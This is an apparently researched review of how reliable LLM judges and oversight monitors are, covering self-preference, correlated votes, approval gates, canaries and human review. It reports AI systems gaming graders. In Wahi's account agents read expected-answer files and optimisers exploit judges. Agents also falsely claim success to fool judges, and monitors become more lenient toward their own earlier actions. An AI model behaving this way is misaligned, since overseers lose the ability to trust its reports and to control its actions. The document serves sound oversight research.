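A well-known result in *Utility Engineering* is that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. An online critic reran this test with a reworded question and found much weaker preferences between nationalities. Someone replying on the paper's behalf argued that the new wording described different states of the world, but conceded that the models do not have one utility function. For example, letting a model reason before it chose brought the exchange rates much closer to equal.

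*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models put consistent dollar values on a person's preferences. The researchers gave six models a description of a traveller's or tenant's wishes and asked how much that person would pay for each option. They also asked how far the price of one option would have to change to make the person indifferent between two. Suppose a model says that someone would pay $300 for one flight and $380 for another. If both have the same listed price, the second flight's price should have to rise by $80 to make the person indifferent. If the model instead answers $30, no single utility function fits its answers. Ford and colleagues found large inconsistencies, especially between the two types of question, that did not average out over repeated calls. They did not test judges, but judges also give both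 single scores and pairwise verdicts, which developers often treat as interchangeable.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* rejects the assumption that inconsistent choices are noise around one ranking. In one task, models chose whom a runaway car should hit. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Across the seven models in the study, inconsistencies remained when the researchers fixed both the prompt and the presentation order.

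Their test is stricter than counting cycles. If a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, then under any single ranking with random noise it should pick A over C at least 70% of the time. A rate of 55% would fail the test without forming a cycle. This helps explain how the study can find incoherence where Mazeika and colleagues found very little.

The mixtures of rankings that often predicted the choices better describe a model that in effect draws one ranking at random and then chooses by it. One ranking was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B's choices in the car dilemmas, but about three were needed for its choices of the funnier joke. More than four were needed for Qwen 2.5 14B's answers about which of two isotopes has the longer half-life, a factual question. The rankings in the isotope task probably represent different ways of guessing, and some of the rankings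 in the moral task might too.

A model may rank outcomes consistently in a choice test and still not change its work to bring about the ones it ranks highly. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven models and predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition in which the sponsor would fund a given outcome if the model won. Judges who could not see the outcome picked the work written for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. The models could have written better, since a plain instruction to try hard improved the work in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task. Clearly harmful outcomes made the work worse. Zhou and Ackerman did not test whether the rankings influence verdicts.

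### When a stable result depends on the wording

Running one prompt many times gives a precise result, but only for that prompt. Suppose a judge picks a related model's answer in 580 of 1,000 runs, when an unbiased judge would pick it in about 500. The margin of error is about 3 percentage points, so the 8-point lean is clearly not chance. Suppose also that ten paraphrases of the prompt give an average lean of 3 points, with a standard deviation of 6 points between wordings. The margin of error on that average is about 4 points, so the general lean could be zero. The 8-point lean would replicate for anyone who copied the original prompt, but it could still come from a phrase in that prompt that gives no reason to prefer either answer.

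To avoid a similar mistake, Kapetanovic and colleagues based their margins of error on the 20 texts rather than the 185,271 valid scores they collected, because more scores for the same text don't show how other texts would score. Judge studies could likewise base their margins of error on the number of wordings. They should also repeat the test later, since models behind a commercial service can change, as the shifting rates in the replication of the peer-preservation study showed.

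Researchers have to decide which rewordings should not change the verdict. Asking which answer is better for a beginner is a new question, so a judge can reasonably change its verdict. The dispute over GPT-4o's exchange rates was about whether the new wording was equivalent or presented a different choice. Listing the equivalent wordings before the experiment prevents either side from choosing them after seeing the results.

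A tendency can survive every rewording without being a preference about the thing being judged. The reaction to emotional tone is among the most stable results in the October comparison. It appeared in all seven language-model judges and in all eight typed decision models, which were tested with three different layouts of the request. But an angry tone isn't evidence that a calculation is wrong. Researchers would first have to confirm that the rewritten answers are as clear as the originals to find out whether the judges are reacting to the emotion or to a loss of clarity that may come with it.

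## Choosing judges and safeguards for an oversight pipeline

Hardly any experiments have applied all five checks to a judge or monitor, so developers usually have to build oversight systems without knowing whether a tendency is a preference or a simpler bias. They can still limit the harm, but the right precautions depend on how the verdicts are used. The same error does different damage in a ranking, in training and at an approval gate, where a monitor decides whether an action may go ahead.

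### How the harm depends on the use

| Use of the verdict | Harm from a biased verdict | Errors that matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking models | A model gets a higher or lower place than it deserves | Favour towards particular models |
| Training reward | The trained model learns to produce whatever the judge overrates | Any error that an answer can reliably trigger |
| Approval gate | A harmful action goes ahead | Wrong approvals |

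A ranking combines many verdicts, so random errors largely cancel out, and a judge that is equally generous to every model leaves the order unchanged. Training is more sensitive to errors because each verdict is a separate reward. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 27 models judge 1,019 recordings of agents using computers and phones, which people had labelled as successes or failures. Rerunning a judge on the same recordings changed 6 to 9% of verdicts, but overall accuracy stayed about the same. These changes hardly affect a comparison between agents, but when two verdicts on a recording differ, one of them would reward a failure or penalise a success in training.

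The judges also wrongly accepted failed runs three times as often as they wrongly rejected successful ones. For the strongest judges, the ratio was about two to one. The set contains 1.3 failures for every success, so a judge with the same error rate on both would make only 1.3 times as many wrong acceptances as wrong rejections.

In about two-thirds of their errors, judges accepted an unfinished task as complete. They relied heavily on the agent's own account of its work. When Sun and colleagues removed the agent's text, accuracy fell by 7.2 percentage points and 22.7% of verdicts changed. Changing which screenshots the judges saw altered only 5 to 7% of verdicts, no more than rerunning the judges with nothing changed. An agent that claims success after failing can therefore mislead the judge. Accepting unfinished tasks was the most common error for all 27 judges, so it can be explained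 without assuming that they favour a particular developer's agents.

### What training does to a judge's errors

Anything that optimises against a judge tends to find such errors. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes months of running systems that automatically rewrite prompts to get higher scores, mostly for contract review. The field report lists twelve kinds of failure, though it gives the total as eleven. In one case, a judge compared an agent's explanations with those of human reviewers. The optimiser began every explanation with a standard opening full of terms the judge favoured. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding defects.

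In other cases the fault was outside the judge. Agents found a file with the expected answers and passed all 47 cases in a contract test, compared with 68.1% without access to files. A data error marked some contracts as compliant even though they lacked required tax clauses, so the optimiser deleted the correct tax rules from the agent's prompt. In an early prototype, the optimiser replaced a judge's whole rubric with a placeholder. The scoring program could no longer read the judge's output and silently recorded a 3 out of 5 for everything. Because 3 was closer to the human average than the judge's usual scores, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected the broken prompt as the best.

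Self-rewarding training, in which a model learns from its own verdicts on its answers, can add to the errors even without an outside optimiser. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) reports that reward errors accumulated during such training and became increasingly generous. Generous errors also did more damage than harsh ones. Rewarding a wrong answer makes it more probable, whereas giving a correct answer too little reward slows learning. If the reward also rises with the model's confidence, training reinforces confident answers, which helps when they are right but makes the model more confident in its mistakes when they are wrong.

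Kim and Choi observed a similar effect in experiments on judges with a preference for a particular animal. When the judge and the student shared a base model, the judge's scores correlated at 0.98 or higher with the probabilities the student gave to the same texts, so training pushed the student towards what it already tended to write. Much of this follows from the design, since the reward was the judge's probability for the text. A judge working through a rubric would probably match the student less closely. Kim and Choi also tested two setups in which the student received only the order of the judge's scores. This made no detectable difference to how much of the animal preference the student picked up, so coarser scores are not a dependable safeguard.

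These results support the claim that self-judged training can amplify a model's existing habits and errors, but they are weaker evidence about values.

### Which model should judge

Developers should avoid using a model to judge itself or its close relatives. They should also avoid using it to judge a model trained on its answers, because of preference leakage. In *Agents-as-Peers* (Margalit, Avram and Taig, 2026), twelve models graded one another and themselves. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark with known answers, the models' accuracy correlated at 0.90 with the scores they received from the other models and at 0.54 with the scores they gave themselves. Part of this gap may come from averaging, since each peer score combines eleven judges' scores.

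An unrelated judge must still be able to tell good answers from bad ones. In their April 2026 study of equally good answers, Yang and colleagues tested models for both this ability and bias for or against their own answers. Thirteen of 20 models picked the better answer in at least 80 of 100 clear-cut pairs. Of those thirteen, six favoured their own answers by more than 8 percentage points, and four were biased against them by more than 8. The other three, Grok 4 Fast, Kimi Linear and one version of DeepSeek-V3, were within 8 points of neutral.

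Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat had the strongest self-preference. It chose its own answer in both orders in 74.1% of equal pairs, compared with 43.4% for a comparable answer by another model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer in only 19.3%, compared with 42.2% for another model's. A judge with this bias against its own answers would be a poor choice for ranking itself, but the bias is weak evidence of how it would grade two unrelated models.

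The test is fairly cheap. Having two models score the 2,000 answers cost $77.81, while Yang and colleagues estimate $5,000 to $7,500 for human graders. A developer should run it on its own kind of task, because the study's results for particular tasks are not reliable enough to use instead. One Qwen model has an overall self-preference of 12 points but at least 34 points on each of the three task types that make up 86% of the questions, and those figures are hard to reconcile.

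The most accurate judge in the computer-use study, Claude Opus 4.8, was also expensive. It was 89.7% accurate, and using it to judge all the recordings once cost about $100. At that price, a million verdicts in training would cost nearly $100,000. A judge that cost about one-fortieth as much was only about 3 percentage points less accurate overall. But on the 284 hardest recordings, the best judge costing under $3 scored 57.0%, while Opus scored 69.7%. Because 70% of those runs were failures, a judge that rejected every run would have had at least as high a raw accuracy as Opus.

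Sun and colleagues trained cheaper reward models on recordings for which several strong judges had given the same verdict. The larger model reached 85.6% accuracy on the full set, at a small fraction of the leading judges' cost. But strong judges also agree when they make the same mistake, and the cheaper model can then learn that mistake.

A newer version of a judge is not necessarily better. In their July 2026 audit, Yang and colleagues (a different group from the April study) found no reliable gain in accuracy from one MiniMax release to the next, and the best judge varied by dataset. After changing judges, a developer needs to re-score some old answers to tell whether higher scores come from better models or a more lenient judge.

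### What the judge should know about authorship and consequences

In experiments by Chae and colleagues, labeling work as the judge's own and labeling it as another model's moved scores in opposite directions, so removing names is a sensible default. This takes almost no effort, but names may appear in more places in a system than its developer remembers.

TRUST, for example, scores political statements using three models called advocates, one critical, one balanced and one charitable. If they disagree, each receives the others' scores and reasons and may revise its own. Dietrich, who works on the system, proposed removing model names from the supervising component's input, from the fact-checker's notes and from what the advocates receive from one another. Role labels would stay, because the supervising component needs to identify which advocate was asked to be critical. The names would return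 to the records after the verdict so that auditors could trace it.

Dietrich (2026), in *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation*, then tested how names affected the advocates by measuring how far an advocate moved towards the other two when it revised its score, on a scale from −2 to 2. Hiding names only at the revision stage changed this movement by less than 0.02 points, whichever models were on the panel. With names visible, Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved 0.22 points towards the others on average, and GPT-5.2 moved 0.64. The choice of model therefore mattered far more than hiding names at this stage.

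Hiding the fact-checker's name as well revealed an effect. When names were visible, members of single-model panels followed one another more, while members of a mixed panel followed one another less. Dietrich attributes the earlier near-zero result to two effects cancelling out. That explanation is doubtful because the fact-checker's name was visible in both versions of the earlier comparison, so it should not have affected the difference between them. In any case, a developer who hides names in one place and sees no change cannot conclude that identity has no influence.

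Removing names also leaves the writing style intact. *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (Dietrich, 2026) found that style can still reveal the model family in short political analyses written in an assigned role, although the original proposal had assumed that such texts would reveal little about the model behind them. A judge may not use those clues even if a trained classifier can. Rewriting every answer in a common style would remove more of them, but it requires an extra model call and could introduce or hide mistakes.

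The prompt should also leave out what will happen after the verdict, since mentioning consequences made some judges flag fewer ambiguous answers. This is easy for a judge that sees only a question and two answers. An agent with access to company files might learn from them that a low grade leads to a shutdown, so its developer would have to restrict its access to those files too.

### How to ask for the verdict

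Yang and colleagues tried to reduce self-preference by changing the judge's task. The judge compared two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer that won most of these comparisons won overall. They reasoned that a familiar style might influence a single overall impression but would be less likely to decide five specific comparisons.

Yang and colleagues tested the five-part method on four judges with strong self-preference. It reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average, but much of that came from LongCat, whose self-preference fell by 69.9%, from 31 percentage points to about 9. The other three must have improved by only 10 to 19% on average, depending on how the overall figure was calculated. Asking for step-by-step reasoning instead sometimes increased self-preference slightly. The five-part method costs more because it needs longer outputs,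 and it should not replace choosing a less biased judge.

Wahi reports gains from an easier change, which was to ask the judge to write its reasons before its score instead of after. Exact agreement with reference scores for code quality rose from 42.6% to 51.9%, and the average error fell from 0.72 to 0.57 on a five-point scale. The rubric stayed the same, and four earlier attempts to improve it had not helped.

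This result is less solid than it looks. Agreement rose from 23 to 28 of 54 code repositories, but 28 is only three more than the original prompt got right. A model also produced the reference scores for 39 of the repositories, after calibration against human scores for the other 15. Putting reasons first is still worth trying because it requires almost no extra resources, but the evidence concerns accuracy, and the April study gives no reason to expect this change to reduce self-preference.

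### Where the monitor sits

For an approval gate, the monitor's position in the conversation may matter more than the wording of its prompt, because self-attribution bias can make a monitor more lenient when the action appears in its own earlier turn.

In a hypothetical example, a monitor reviews 100 harmful actions in a fresh context and approves 4. If the same monitor instead answers a follow-up question in the conversation where it took the actions, and its approvals rise fivefold, it approves 20. Khullar and colleagues found a fivefold rise in one setting with compromised code, but the effect may be smaller or larger elsewhere.

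The difference could be hard to see in overall accuracy. If the 100 harmful actions are among 10,000 actions, the 16 extra approvals lower accuracy by only 0.16 percentage points. A developer should therefore track the share of harmful actions that the monitor approves separately from the share of harmless actions that it blocks.

A fresh context costs more to run. The monitor should see the user's request and the proposed action, since it may otherwise block legitimate actions, but it may not need the agent's explanation. In the computer-use study, removing the agent's reasoning while keeping a record of its actions lowered accuracy by only 1.8 points. Accuracy counts wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections together, so this figure does not show whether the judges became less lenient.

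### Why more judges may not help

If judges made independent errors, a majority vote would usually be more accurate than one competent judge. In practice, they often make the same mistakes. For n votes with equal variance and an average correlation ρ between their errors, the variance of the average is (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n times that of a single vote. The panel therefore carries as much information as

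n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. With nine votes and a correlation of 0.5, that is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.5) = 1.8.

| Number of votes | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.7 | Correlation 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 9 | 9.0 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

At a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of votes carries the information of only two.

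In the July audit, Yang and colleagues sampled several verdicts from the same judge and took a majority vote. On LLMBar, a set of tricky comparisons, errors correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges. The smallest Qwen judge scored 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

On their own, those three scores are a poor test of voting because the judge was right less than half the time. Five votes would have lowered its accuracy to about 43% even if its errors had been independent. The results for all the juries made from one model are better evidence. On LLMBar, a formula that assumed independent errors predicted those results with a median error of 7.8 points, compared with 0.8 for one that included the correlation. Juries of different models also did worse than independence would predict, so mixing model families did not fully solve the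 problem.

Sun and colleagues found the same pattern in computer-use tasks. A majority vote of the top three judges was about one point more accurate than the best judge alone, at several times the cost. They also report that at least one judge in the pool was right in 99% of cases, but a pipeline would still need a way to tell which judge was right. A judge that always accepts and one that always rejects would together reach 100% on this measure.

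A second monitor at the gate has the same limitation. In the illustration, the fresh-context monitor wrongly approves 4% of harmful actions. With an equally good second monitor that must also approve each action, 0.16% of harmful actions would get through if the two monitors' errors were independent. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, about 2.1% would get through (0.04² + 0.5 × 0.04 × 0.96). The second monitor would still roughly halve the number of harmful actions that get through, but it would also block more harmless ones.

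Panels are most useful against biases that differ between judges. If each judge favours only its own answers, the other judges can outvote it. But if they all favour polished writing or accept an agent's claim of success, voting won't correct the error.

### Moving judges towards a consensus

*UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the average of several judges to correct each one. Ten models compared pairs of one another's answers, and the paper converted the results into Elo ratings, as used in chess. After each comparison, the winner's rating rises and the loser's falls, by more if the result is surprising.

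UDA adds a small neural network that adjusts the result and the size of the rating change, based on how similar the two answers are to each other and to the judge's own answer to the same question. Zhang and colleagues trained the network, without human labels, to bring each judge's ratings closer to the average of all ten judges. They then tested it on 100 new requests that had human ratings.

| Method | Spread between judges (rating points) | Correlation with human ratings |
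|---|---|---|
| Original ratings from single judges | 194 | 0.65 |
| UDA | 71 | 0.81 |
| UDA without the comparison to the judge's own answer | 66 | 0.51 |
| Plain average of all ten judges | Not applicable | 0.89 |

Before the correction, judges rated their own answers between 21% below and 56% above what the other judges gave them. Afterwards, the range was 15% below to 4% above. The correction can make judges that were already well calibrated less accurate, because it moves them towards the average.

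Without the judge's own answer, the method brought the judges' ratings closer to each other than the full version did, but left them further from people's ratings, so agreement between judges is not enough to show that a correction worked. The plain average also beat UDA, so a developer who already has verdicts from all ten judges may as well use the average. UDA makes more sense for improving one judge's ratings when running all ten every time would be too expensive. Each correlation here covers only ten models, so small differences between methods would mean little.

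### Checks that a judge cannot overrule

Wahi's main recommendation is to let fixed rules reject a change even when a judge approves it. In the system described in the field report, one model proposes a change to a prompt, a program checks it, and another model reviews it. Let M be 1 if the change passes the program's checks and 0 if it fails, let T be the same for the reviewing model, and let R be the pass rate on test cases. The system applies a change only if

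M = 1 and T = 1

and keeps it only if

R after the change ≥ R before it.

The program checks, for example, whether the new prompt still produces output in the required format and whether it tells the agent to read files it should not need. No model can both propose a change and apply it. Over about fifty rounds, the safeguards stopped or reversed 13 changes. Six of these had lowered the pass rate, including one that cut it from 88.9% to 33.3%.

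Another safeguard is a canary, a test case that no honest agent can pass. Wahi discovered its value by accident when agents passed a contract case that wrongly required them to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. The only plausible explanation was that they had read the expected answer. A perfect score on a test set that includes a canary is therefore a reason to investigate.

The system also hides some cases from the models that propose changes. In the largest test, one round of optimisation raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the 81 visible cases and by 10.5 points on the 19 hidden ones. This is some evidence that the improvement was real, although the hidden gain was only two cases.

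Fixed rules also produce errors. One program rejected correct quotations from contracts because the quotations left out standard wording, and another crashed on a correct answer in an unexpected format. For free-form answers, a model judge determined the pass rate, so the last check in the formula could inherit that judge's bias. The field report also doesn't compare the system with one that lacks the safeguards, and it lists some of the judge's errors as unsolved, such as treating a stray semicolon as worse than an illegal contract term.

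Good records at least make such errors easier to find. Judges in the July audit also debated their verdicts, and accuracy rose by as much as 31.7 points. But the program had counted unreadable first answers as votes for answer A without recording how often, so Yang and colleagues could not tell how much of the gain came from the debate. Storing the raw output and every parsing failure would have prevented this and also exposed the missing rubric in Wahi's prototype.

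### Cross-checking with a rival's model

A laboratory that grades its own models can have a competitor's model repeat some of the grading. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test of six models from five companies on pairs of requests from opposing political sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, including its own, on whether each model had treated both sides with similar depth and care. Anthropic then had Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5 grade a subsample.

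GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet on 92% of the verdicts about even-handedness, and Opus agreed with Sonnet on 94%. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed with each other on 85%. Chance alone would produce high agreement, because most answers were even-handed. The six models' scores averaged about 90%, and two graders that each passed 90% of cases at random would agree 82% of the time.

Sonnet's overall scores for the six models correlated above 0.99 with Opus's and at 0.86 with GPT-5's. The two Claude models therefore applied more similar standards than Sonnet and GPT-5 did, and a second grader from the same company would have made the results look more certain than they were.

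According to the appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, which covers 250 prompts, Claude and GPT-5 disagreed most when grading Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but avoided the request, for example by saying only that the issue was complex. It also passed some pairs in which both answers were helpful but one was clearly more persuasive. Claude gave both kinds of pair lower marks. Part of the disagreement may be technical. Anthropic used token probabilities for Claude's verdicts but had only GPT-5's written answers, so it could not set the same threshold for both.

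Neither grader's company made Llama 4, so this disagreement looks more like a difference in standards than favour towards a maker. The cross-check was useful because it identified disputed cases. Anthropic had to read those cases, not just calculate an agreement rate, to find that the graders applied different standards for "even-handed".

### When a person should look

People cannot read everything. Labelling the 1,019 computer-use recordings took about 800 hours, or 47 minutes each. Three people judged every recording, and when they disagreed, two senior reviewers discussed it and decided. An oversight system can use model judges for the initial verdicts and send a case to a person when:

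- judges from different families disagree
- the verdict changes on a rerun or when the answers swap places
- a fixed rule and a judge reach different conclusions
- an agent passes a canary case, or its score rises suddenly
- the judge refuses to give a verdict

Even the first rule could take a lot of human time. When Sun and colleagues built their training data, strong judges agreed closely enough on only about 85% of recordings. If people reviewed the remaining 15% at 47 minutes each, every 1,000 recordings would require almost 120 hours of human review. A developer might accept that for a benchmark it builds once, but not for a reward in training, where it would be simpler to discard the disputed cases.

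Disagreement also doesn't reveal mistakes that all the judges share, so people need to check some unanimous verdicts too. A random sample is enough to find common errors in a ranking or a reward, but it works badly for a gate. In the illustration with 10,000 actions, suppose the monitor approves 20 harmful actions along with nearly all of the 9,900 harmless ones. A person who reads a random 1% of the approvals has less than a one in five chance of seeing any of the 20 harmful actions.

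Planting known harmful actions gives a much clearer answer. A hundred would easily distinguish a monitor that approves 4% of them from one that approves 20%. The planted actions have to reach the monitor in the same way as real ones, because monitors looked more reliable on stored examples than they were when judging their own actions.

Human reviewers need testing too. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, paid testers caught far fewer of the commands than the monitor did. The testers were approving actions while doing other work, so reviewers given a few selected cases and enough time may do better, but a developer should measure that before relying on it.
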